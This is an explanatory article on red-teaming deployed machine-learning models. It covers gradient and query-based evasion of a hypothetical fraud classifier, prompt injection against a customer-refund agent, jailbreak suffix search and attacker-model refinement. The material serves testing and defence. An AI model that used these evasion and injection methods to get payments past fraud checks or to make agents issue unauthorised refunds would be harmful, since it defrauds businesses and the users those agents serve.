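# Red teaming of deployed machine-learning models

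## What is red teaming of a deployed machine-learning model?

Red teaming a deployed machine-learning model means searching for inputs that make it fail, then reporting the failures so that its developers can fix them. The testers act as attackers, with the owner's permission. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines red teaming more broadly as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often using an attacker's methods. These weaknesses include unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. People can do this work by hand, but red-teaming engines now do much of it. These are programs that generate attack inputs, send them to the model, evaluate the responses and record the successful attacks.

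### The model and the system around it

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit a set of examples as closely as possible. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. In the tests described here, the parameters no longer change. The model being tested, called the target model, computes its outputs the same way for an attacker as for any other user.

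Once deployed, a model is part of a larger system. The AI red team at the chip maker NVIDIA counts the web server that hosts the model, the store of training data and any system that makes a decision from the model's output as parts of a machine-learning system. A language model usually also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the application's designer places ahead of the user's text) and filters on its input and output. It may have tools for searching documents, sending emails or running code. Users and attackers interact with the whole deployed system, which consists of the target model and its filters, instructions, tools and permissions.

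A model can fail without the whole system failing, because a filter may catch an input that defeats the model on its own. A minor model error can also become serious once other software acts on it. In one of NVIDIA's examples, developers pass a language model's output straight to a command that executes Python code, so an attacker can use a prompt to run code.

Before deployment, developers measure a model's performance on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. The result shows how well the model handles similar inputs, but an attacker has no reason to send similar inputs. If a spam filter classifies 99% of ordinary messages correctly, a spammer who works out what the other 1% have in common can send only messages like those.

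Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave this problem an early formal statement. Standard learning methods assume that the process which generates the data runs independently of the classifier. In spam, intrusion and fraud detection that assumption fails, because the people on the other side change what they send in response to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues describe an adversary who starts from a malicious input *x* and can change each of its features (measured properties, such as the presence of a word) at a price. The adversary looks for an altered input *x′* that the classifier will accept as innocent, and sends it only if

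W(x, x′) < ΔU,

where W(x, x′) is the summed price of all the changes and ΔU is what the adversary gains by getting through. A spammer, for instance, will not edit an email so heavily that it stops selling the product.

The attacker's task is therefore to find the smallest change that moves an input across the classifier's boundary. Accuracy on test data does not measure how small that change is. A model can classify nearly every test example correctly even if a small change to any of them would change its classification. Vassilev and colleagues mention a possible explanation for image classifiers, which is that the models rely on patterns that do not match human perception. An attacker can alter such a pattern without changing how the picture looks to a person.

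### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army played in the early 19th century, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, red stood for the Soviet Union. The practice reached computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

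Attacks on learning systems developed separately, and spam filters were an early target. By 2004, as Dalvi and colleagues describe, spammers had learned to defeat filters that add up the evidence of individual words. They inserted words typical of legitimate email, broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and adapted when the filters changed. In their formal model, Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and showed, on real spam data, how an attacker could first learn enough about a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted features) to construct attacks on it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Biggio and colleagues, found an effective general method for constructing deceptive inputs, which also worked on neural networks.

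The two traditions met after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise at the time. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes red teaming as an established part of evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Red teams now also test agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions through tools.

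Majumdar and colleagues object that red teaming no longer does what it did in the military, where a red team questioned a plan before anyone carried it out. Testing a model that is already built comes too late for that. They would have red teams work at seven stages, from first idea to retirement, beginning with whether the problem needs AI at all. This warning about scope is sound, since a model can resist every attack and still be the wrong tool. It does not justify skipping tests of the finished model, and they keep such tests as the "micro-level" half of their proposal.

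### Access and the main kinds of deceptive input

What an attacker can find depends heavily on their access. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that measure how the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly, for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. They use "gray-box" for anything between white-box and black-box, such as when an attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

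Black-box tests more closely match the access most outsiders have. White-box tests are still worth running because they show how the model performs in the worst case. Keeping the parameters secret also protects the model less than it seems to, since an attacker can often create a deceptive input using a different model and then use it against the target.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within stated limits so that the model gives a wrong output. The definition needs these limits because without them an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and claim success. For images, the limit is usually a maximum size of change, often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have also made a classifier misread road signs by adding black and white stickers, which are visible but look harmless. Altered text must keep its meaning, and an altered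 record of network traffic must remain one that a real network could produce. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images produced impossible traffic records when researchers applied them without modification.

Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods than tiny, calculated changes, so an engine that tries only such changes would miss much of what they do. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without mathematical optimisation. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify identities, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some of them with masks or deepfakes.

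A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce content its developer's policy forbids, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play or an unusual encoding. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single run of text, so a sentence in a web page reaches the model in much the same form as the designer's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands typed into a form field.

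An injection is direct when the user supplies the injected text. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in an email, document or web page that the model will read later, and the user is often the victim. For example, planted text could make an assistant with access to a mailbox forward private messages to the attacker. The terms "injection" and "jailbreak" overlap in practice, because planted text can also carry a jailbreak.

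### Where these attacks stand in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They distinguish four goals: disrupting the service (availability), forcing wrong or manipulated outputs (integrity), obtaining confidential information (privacy) and, for systems that generate content, getting around restrictions on their use (misuse). The table lists the main families of attack in simplified form.

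| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | The model learns errors or a hidden trigger |
| Model poisoning | Training | The model's parameters | The model contains malicious behaviour |
| Evasion, by adversarial examples | Deployment | The input | Wrong prediction |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries to the model | The attacker learns about its architecture or parameters |
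| Privacy attacks on training data | Deployment | Queries to the model | The attacker learns about the records used in training |
| Direct prompting, including jailbreaks | Deployment | The user's own prompt | Forbidden content, leaked instructions or misuse of tools |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Material that the model reads | Manipulated answers, leaked data or disrupted service |

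NIST places model extraction under privacy because a model's architecture and parameters are confidential information too. Extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who has recovered enough of a model can attack it as if they had white-box access. Membership inference, one of the attacks on training data, determines whether a particular record was in the training set. That can be harmful by itself, for instance when the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease.

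Training and deployment overlap when a model keeps learning from its users. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down less than 24 hours later because users had poisoned it through their conversations. Users cannot poison a model with fixed parameters this way, but an attacker may still tamper with a collection of documents it consults.

The following sections focus on deceptive inputs to finished models: adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Poisoning, extraction and privacy attacks require different tests. NIST's taxonomy excludes both inaccuracy that no attacker provoked and conventional attacks on the computers that host a model.

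### One payment through a red-teaming engine

The running example is a hypothetical classifier that detects payment fraud. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues listed fraud detection as a field where perpetrators learn to avoid whatever gave them away before. The classifier receives each card payment as 1,000 numerical features, which the company's software computes and scales to between 0 and 1. These features describe such things as the amount, the hour, the delivery address, the age of the account and the customer's past purchases. The model returns a score from 0 to 1, and the deployed system blocks any payment that scores 0.5 or more. A fraudster can choose the amount and the hour but cannot make an account older. Many features also change together, since changing the amount changes the day's total.

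Vassilev and colleagues name three components of automated red teaming for language models: an attacker model, a target model and a judge. To produce usable reports, an engine also needs a connection to the target, an explicit threat model and a log. A $900 purchase made with a stolen card at three in the morning, which the classifier scores at 0.91, can show how these parts fit together.

The engine's **connection** delivers inputs in the form the target accepts and returns the responses. It determines what the test can reach, which may be a bare model file with its gradients or the complete system with all its rules. Here the engine connects to a test copy of the complete system, so no real money moves. It has black-box access, meaning it receives only the score and the decision.

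The testers write a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how many attempts the attacker gets. This attacker wants a purchase with the stolen card to go through and may make 200 attempts, changing the amount, the hour and the delivery address, as long as the goods are worth at least $600. The attacker sees every score, which is a generous assumption because a real fraudster would usually learn only whether the payment went through.

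The attack generator proposes altered payments within those limits. It lowers the amount to $640 and moves the purchase to two in the afternoon. The company's software recomputes every feature that depends on these values, and the score falls to 0.58, so the payment is still blocked. Some attempts later, the generator tries $610 with delivery to a collection point near the cardholder's home, and the score is 0.43. How the generator chooses each attempt depends on the search method, and methods differ greatly in how many attempts they need.

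The **judge** is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether the attack succeeded. In this case, a short program can confirm that the system let the payment through, that only permitted features changed directly, and that the purchase still takes at least $600 from a stolen card. If the judge checked only the score, the engine could turn the fraud into a harmless payment and count that as a success. Judging a language model is harder because it means deciding whether an answer is harmful, or whether an agent carried out the planted instruction. Engines often use another model as the judge, and its mistakes then affect every figure the engine produces.

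The engine keeps a **log** of the original payment and every altered version, along with the responses, the number of attempts, the threat model, the judge's decision and the exact version of the target. The log includes failed attempts because they are needed to calculate the success rate. The people who write the report work from these records. A developer who sends the $610 payment to the same version, with the same account history, should get 0.43 again.

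## How does an engine find inputs that fool a classifier?

An engine's attack generator uses optimisation to find inputs that fool a classifier. It alters an input to raise or lower a number, such as a fraud score, within a limit on how far the input may change. Researchers developed most of the methods on images, where an input is a long list of pixel values, but the same mathematics applies to the 1,000 numbers that describe a card payment.

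### Two ways to state the problem

One version fixes the permitted change and looks for the alteration that makes the model most wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S.

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. The change δ is a list of numbers, one for each feature of x, that the engine adds to those features. S is the set of changes that the threat model permits. L is the loss, which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct label and grows as that probability falls. An attacker adjusts δ to raise the loss, which training lowers by adjusting θ.

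A common choice of S lets every feature change by at most a fixed amount ε. The limit has to suit the data. Mądry and colleagues point out that if ε exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

The other version fixes the result and looks for the smallest change that produces it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put it this way:

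minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r in [0, 1]ᵐ.

The change is now written r, and ‖r‖₂ is its size. The classifier f returns a label, l is the label the attacker wants, and m is the number of features. The last condition keeps every feature between 0 and 1. An attacker who accepts any wrong label replaces the first condition with f(x + r) ≠ y. For a fraud classifier with only two labels, the two conditions are equivalent.

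Both versions need a way to measure the size of the change, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ones. L0 counts the features that changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it can stay small when many features each change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature, so the ε above is a limit on L∞. None of them perfectly measures what a person would notice in a picture.

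The first version gives a yes or no for each input at a stated limit, and the second gives a distance, which is more informative but harder to obtain. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the smallest-change problem as NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Practical attacks approximate the smallest change, and some greatly overestimate it, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used formal verification to prove that certain adversarial examples were the closest possible. Such proofs take too much computation for large networks, so engines rely on search.

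### One step along the gradient

With white-box access, an engine can calculate which way to move each feature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The engine first runs x through the model and computes the loss. It then uses backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies gradients during training, to find ∇ₓL, the slope of the loss with respect to each feature. This is the only gradient calculation the attack requires. The engine keeps only the sign of each slope and moves the feature by ε in that direction. Finally, it clips any feature that has left its valid range.

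The hypothetical fraud classifier shows why such a simple step can work. Suppose the classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each of the 1,000 features by a weight and adds up the results. Some weights are 0.01 and the rest are -0.01. The sum is the raw score, and the classifier flags a payment as fraud when it is above zero. The logistic function converts the raw score to the scale from 0 to 1, where zero becomes 0.5. One fraudulent payment has a raw score of 0.6.

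The attacker, who may change every feature by 0.1, lowers those with a positive weight and raises those with a negative weight. Each change lowers the raw score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so a thousand of them lower it from 0.6 to −0.4, and the payment passes as legitimate. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the score can move by εmn, where ε is the permitted change to each feature, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. The total effect therefore grows with the number of features even though ε stays the same.

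Random changes of the same size barely move the raw score, because most of them cancel out. If the attacker randomly raised or lowered each feature by 0.1, the score would typically move by about 0.03.

If the attacker controls only 200 of the features, the raw score can fall by at most 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, to 0.4, and the classifier still flags the payment. To flip the decision, the attacker would have to move each of the 200 features by more than 0.3, compared with more than 0.06 if they controlled all 1,000. These two figures are the answers to the smallest-change problem for this payment, measured by L∞. Because the classifier and the payment are the same in both cases, the difference shows how much a result depends on the threat model.

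The sign method is exact for a linear model, meaning that no other change within the limit does more damage. For a neural network it is an approximation, but it was good enough to fool the networks of 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With ε at 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those answers. A linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones.

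A network's slope at the original input can be a poor guide to its slope further along the direction of an attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the input space into regions in which a network is exactly linear. The original input and its altered version lay in different regions, and the attack's direction crossed more region boundaries than a random one did. This counts against applying to deep networks the earlier conclusion of Goodfellow and colleagues that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

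### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent deals with this by calculating the gradient again after each short step. The engine starts from x, or from a random point within the permitted limits, and repeats the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the current version of the input, and α is the step length, usually much smaller than ε. Π is projection, which moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The engine stops after a set number of steps, then often restarts from a different random point and keeps the best result. On the linear fraud classifier, the extra steps and restarts would find no better input than the single step does, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

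The extra steps make an attack on a neural network more effective. Mądry and colleagues tested a network they had trained to resist such attacks, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. On MNIST, a single step left a network's accuracy at 95.6%. Their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradient calculations for each digit, reduced it to 89.3%.

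More restarts eventually stop helping. For each of a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, but allowed that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss that such a search would not find.

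The function that the attacker optimises also matters. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the first one's probability outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner compared different functions and built three new attacks, one for each measure of distance. These attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with or without the defence. Adversarial examples still existed for the defended networks, but the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

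### Searching from confidence scores

An engine without the parameters cannot run backpropagation, but it can measure slopes by experiment. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea. The engine raises one feature by a tiny amount h and queries the model, then lowers the same feature by h and queries again:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

The left side is the slope of the loss for feature i, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, so only this feature changes. The engine calculates the loss from the confidence scores the model returns. Once it has the slopes, it can take a step as before.

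This two-sided difference takes two queries per feature, so estimating the slopes for the fraudster's 200 features takes 400 queries, twice the 200 attempts allowed in the example's threat model. A one-sided difference compares each raised value with the unaltered payment, which the engine queries only once. That takes 201 queries, but the estimate is generally less accurate when the loss function is curved.

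Estimating the full gradient takes too many queries for large images. Inception-v3, an image classifier of the time, takes 268,203 numbers as input, so each estimate needs 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the slopes of a few pixels at a time and changed those pixels immediately. They also searched for coarser changes described by fewer numbers, and prioritized the pixels that mattered most. They reported in 2017 that this attack did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

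Another way to save queries is to move all the features at once. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes two versions. In the first, the engine takes a small step in a random direction and uses the change in the score to roughly estimate the slope in that direction. In the second, called random search, the engine tries a random change and keeps it only if the score moves the right way, so it doesn't need to estimate the slope. The Square attack is a random search that changes square patches of an image.

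### Searching from labels alone

Small experiments reveal very little to a fraudster who sees only the decision, because almost every tiny change leaves it as it was. The exception is an input right at the boundary between the two decisions, where a tiny change can tip it either way. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use this fact to search from labels alone:

1. The engine finds any input that already gets the wrong label. It can do this by adding random noise to the original until the label changes, as *Back in Black* (2021) describes, or by starting from a real example of the other class.
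2. It draws a line from that input to the original and repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line's length.
3. From this boundary point it takes many small steps in random directions and asks for the label each time. It adds up the directions that kept the wrong label and subtracts those that restored the correct one. The average points roughly along the gradient.
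4. It moves in that direction, and halves the length of the move until the new input still has the wrong label.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new input, which should lead to a boundary point closer to the original.

Step 3 uses most of the queries. With 100 random directions and ten halvings, one round takes a little over 110. An earlier method, the Boundary Attack, also made random moves near the boundary but discarded every move that restored the correct label. HopSkipJumpAttack uses the information from those moves too, and in the original paper's experiments it needed significantly fewer queries. Under certain assumptions about the smoothness of the boundary, a version with access to the true gradient provably settles at a point that no small adjustment can improve, though a closer adversarial example may exist elsewhere.

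Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. How hard it is to make that many depends on the system. In 2019 Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 1,000 queries would have taken less than a minute. A fraudster who must attempt a payment for every query would find 1,000 far harder, and many similar requests in a short time can look suspicious.

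Label-only search is also useful to testers with full access to the model. It does not use the model's gradients, so a defence that only makes those gradients useless will not stop it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues suggest HopSkipJumpAttack as a simple first test of a new defence.

### Attacking a substitute

An engine can also search on a substitute model that does the same task, either one it trains or an existing one. It attacks the substitute with full white-box access, then sends the resulting input to the target. The search itself needs no queries to the target, but if the engine has to label the substitute's training examples by querying the target, those queries count towards the attack's query total.

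Different models often make the same mistakes, so an input made to fool one can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples for one network also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. The rates varied widely in their early tests on handwritten digits. Examples made for one small network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, while examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. They had changed each digit only enough to fool the first network, which left little margin for differences between the two. Carlini and Wagner later used high-confidence examples, which lie well past the first model's decision boundary, and these transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one.

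The success of a transferred attack depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target, as tests on CIFAR-10 by Mądry and colleagues show. A seven-step attack computed directly on their resistant network reduced its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. The same attack computed on a separately trained copy reduced the target's accuracy to 64.2%. When the copy had been trained without attack data, the target's accuracy fell only to 86.0%. A tester who had tried only this last substitute would have found almost no weakness.

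The method has worked outside image benchmarks. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained a model to imitate ProofPoint's email protection system and used what they learned from the copy to evade the real system.

The table compares the access and cost of the five methods.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for each input |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | Parameters and gradients | One gradient calculation |
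| Projected gradient descent | Parameters and gradients | One gradient calculation per step, multiplied by the number of restarts (7 to 2,000 in the tests above) |
| Two-sided differences | Confidence scores | Two queries per feature for each full gradient (400 for 200 features) |
| Boundary search | Labels | Often several hundred queries |
| Transfer | A substitute model, or the data or queries to train one | No queries during the search, and one to try the result |

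### Changes that nobody can make

A change can satisfy every condition in the formulas and still be impossible, because the formulas let each feature vary independently, while the features of a real payment are connected. Suppose the fraudster's 200 features all depend on three choices: the amount, the hour and the delivery address. Following the gradient may lead to a record that no real payment could produce, for example by lowering the amount while raising the total for the day, or by setting a yes-or-no feature to 0.4.

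The worked example is therefore optimistic for the attacker. The fall of 0.2 is the most that changes of 0.1 to these features could produce, and the feasible changes will probably produce less. The figure of 400 queries also assumes that the engine can send a list of features directly to the model. Through an ordinary payment form, it could not change one feature while holding the other 199 fixed.

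Vassilev and colleagues describe several ways to keep the search realistic. FENCE, a framework applied to detectors of malicious websites and network traffic, builds the relationships between features into a gradient search. Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules that valid records follow and adjusted each altered record to satisfy them. Pierazzi and colleagues altered Android malware directly, in ways that left it a real program, so they did not have to work out afterwards which program would produce a given list of features. The engine that tested the $900 purchase likewise altered the payment itself, so every attempt was a payment that someone could make.

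The small limit ε, which suits pictures, may also be the wrong constraint for such data. A fraudster has no reason to keep each feature within 0.1 of its original value, as long as the goods are still worth stealing. A search restricted to small changes would miss a payment that differs greatly from the first attempt but gets past the classifier.

Physical objects raise a different difficulty, because the attacker cannot set every pixel in the camera's picture exactly, as they could in an image file. Distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera's limitations all change the pixels, and any of these can undo a finely calculated pattern. One response is expectation over transformation, in which the engine simulates many views of the object and looks for one pattern that works across them.

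The attacker must also be able to make the altered part. Sharif and colleagues confined their changes to printed eyeglass frames, which a person could wear to evade a face-recognition system or to pass as someone else. An object detector is harder to fool than a classifier because it examines many overlapping areas of the scene at different scales, and the pattern has to work in all of them.

### What Counterfit and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox automate

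Testers usually run these searches with ready-made code, such as the library of attacks in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming*, the documentation of a commercial testing product, mentions two of the library's algorithms for copying a model, CopycatCNN and KnockoffNets. Both send inputs to the target and train a new model on its outputs. CopycatCNN needs only labels, while KnockoffNets uses the full set of probabilities. The tester can then use the copy as the substitute in a transfer attack.

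Microsoft's Counterfit organises whole attacks on a target and handles images, text, audio and tabular data. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe it as a framework with plug-ins for different families of attack, from the gradient sign method and projected gradient descent to black-box methods that use substitute models or genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and mutate the most successful inputs. They say that using it well still requires a specialist to choose the attacks, tune their settings and combine them by hand. Dheekonda also worked on Counterfit, but all three work for Dreadnode, which sells an alternative, so they have an interest in stressing that burden.

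Dreadnode's documentation describes how such tools test a fraud classifier. The tester supplies the model's address, its input format and a query limit. The software runs the chosen search and records the altered input and the model's output at successive steps. It then reports whether the label changed, how far the altered input is from the original, how many features changed and how many queries the search used. For inputs with many features, the documentation advises against ZOO and recommends HopSkipJumpAttack or the Boundary Attack instead. The documentation describes how the product is meant to work and is not evidence of how often its attacks succeed.

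Newer tools include more attacks and checks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an open-source framework with more than 50 attacks and a check for defences that merely hide the gradient. Testers still need a threat model, however many attacks a tool includes. For example, a fraudster cannot make an account older, but software that minimises L2 distance will not rule out that change unless the tester adds the constraint.

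### How well classifiers resist in 2025 and 2026

More than a decade of work has produced classifiers that are harder to fool but still far from secure. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate was an open problem. They named three kinds of defence that have remained effective. Adversarial training adds attack data to a model's training data. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It can guarantee that no change below a certain L2 size will alter the answer, but usually only for some inputs. Formal verification can prove that a network resists a stated set of changes, but it takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large networks.

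*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested models from RobustBench, a public benchmark for classifiers designed to resist attack. It used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 4 on a scale of 255. Eleven models in the lower part of a ranking of seventeen, all from work published between 2020 and 2024, classified 70% to 79% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several searches, their accuracy still fell to between 39% and 54%. Stronger models exist, so these figures are not the best achievable.

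Testers combine methods because a single method can miss inputs that fool the model. In the same measurements, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of each of the eleven models by 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points more than 100 steps of projected gradient descent did. An engine using only projected gradient descent would have counted the photographs that account for this difference as safe.

These results cannot replace a test of a fraud classifier, because they measure resistance to tiny changes in pixels. A fraudster may make large changes to a few features and none to the rest. The tester has to run the search again on the fraud classifier itself, with changes a fraudster could make.

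## How does an engine find inputs that mislead a language model or agent?

An engine attacks a language model by sending it text, reading the response and trying again. A second language model often writes the attempts. Text has no direct equivalent of the small numerical changes that work against a classifier, so the engine needs other ways to choose its next attempt.

Suppose the company with the fraud classifier also uses an agent to answer customers' emails about blocked payments. The agent can look up payments and issue refunds. An attacker wants to email it a prompt injection that makes it refund a purchase to the attacker's account. The engine's task is to find an email that does this.

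### Why text is harder to search than numbers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An engine can change a number, such as a payment's amount, in small steps, but it can change a token only by replacing it with another. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions.

The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Text therefore has no natural counterpart to the limit ε, which kept an altered picture recognisable. Instead, the threat model usually limits where the attacker can write. In this example, the attacker can write only in the body of one email and cannot change the company's instructions or payment records.

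An engine can judge an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that a language model's failures depend on behaviour and context. A response may be unsafe because it leaks information, follows a planted instruction or misuses a tool. With an agent, the judge may have to check several steps. For example, an assistant might read an email, look up a payment, issue a refund and write a reply, and the attack can fail at any of these steps.

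*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to make agents take a specified harmful action across 41 scenarios. In 32 of them, an attack had to pass two checks. A program tested whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model assessed whether the agent's final reply met further conditions, such as hiding the attack from the user.

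The same attack can also work once and fail the next time, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A refusal also gives little information about how close an attempt came to succeeding. The label-only search on classifiers could get around this by finding the boundary on a line between two inputs, but an engine can't do the same with two emails because there is no such line between them.

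### Fixed collections of probes

The simplest engine sends a stored list of attacks and records which ones succeed, without searching for new ones. Much of garak, an open-source tool that NVIDIA supports, works this way. *garak* (2024) compares the tool to Nmap, a network scanner that sends packets and analyses the responses to discover computers and services.

In garak, a generator connects to the target, which can be anything that takes text and returns text. A probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a detector checks the responses for signs of it. Optional components called buffs alter the prompts before they reach the target, for instance by rewording them. A harness selects which probes to run and passes the outputs to the right detectors. To test the refund assistant, a probe could send several dozen known injections inside customer emails while a detector looked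 for calls to the refund function, and the test would end once the probe had sent them all.

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run, and a developer can repeat it on every new version and compare the results. But the attacks do not adapt to the target, and developers can see them in advance. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may over-optimise their models for static tests and gain a false sense of security. A clean result shows that the listed attacks failed, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks that are not on the list.

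### Searching over tokens

Token search is the most similar method to the gradient methods used on classifiers. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published a well-known version, which adds a suffix to a forbidden request and keeps changing the suffix until the target complies. The engine compares suffixes by the probability that the target will begin its answer with compliant words. This probability changes gradually, and the engine can calculate it even while the target still refuses.

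The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the engine can compute a gradient for those numbers to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the probability. The estimate is rough because the gradient describes only very small changes, while replacing a token is a large one. The engine therefore tests a batch of promising replacements, calculates the true probability for each and keeps the best. It repeats this until the attack succeeds or it reaches a step limit. The finished suffix often makes no sense to people.

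*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of such optimisation methods: they often require white-box access, they use many queries, and their results transfer poorly to new models or settings. Wei and colleagues, however, cite the suffixes of Zou and colleagues as evidence that attack strings can transfer between models. As with classifiers, the failure of a transferred attack is only weak evidence that the target is robust.

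Genetic algorithms, which some black-box attacks on classifiers also use, can search for prompts without gradients.

### An attacker model that revises its attempts

An engine can use a language model, called the attacker model, to write attacks in ordinary language and revise them after reading the target's responses. This requires only black-box access. The engine gives the attacker model a goal, such as an unauthorised refund, along with the earlier attempts, the responses and usually a judge's score for each. The attacker model then writes the next attempt. *Jailbreaking black box large language models in twenty queries* (Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of this kind. Mehrotra and colleagues arranged the attempts as a tree, so that the engine tries several revisions of each promising attempt and drops the weaker branches. Both searches stop when an attack succeeds or the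 queries run out.

The engine could spend the same queries on independent attempts, each written without seeing any response. If every attempt has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, fifty attempts will succeed at least once 64% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, fifty attempts raise it only to about 0.5%. Repeated independent attempts are therefore a reasonable way to break a weak target but very slow against a strong one.

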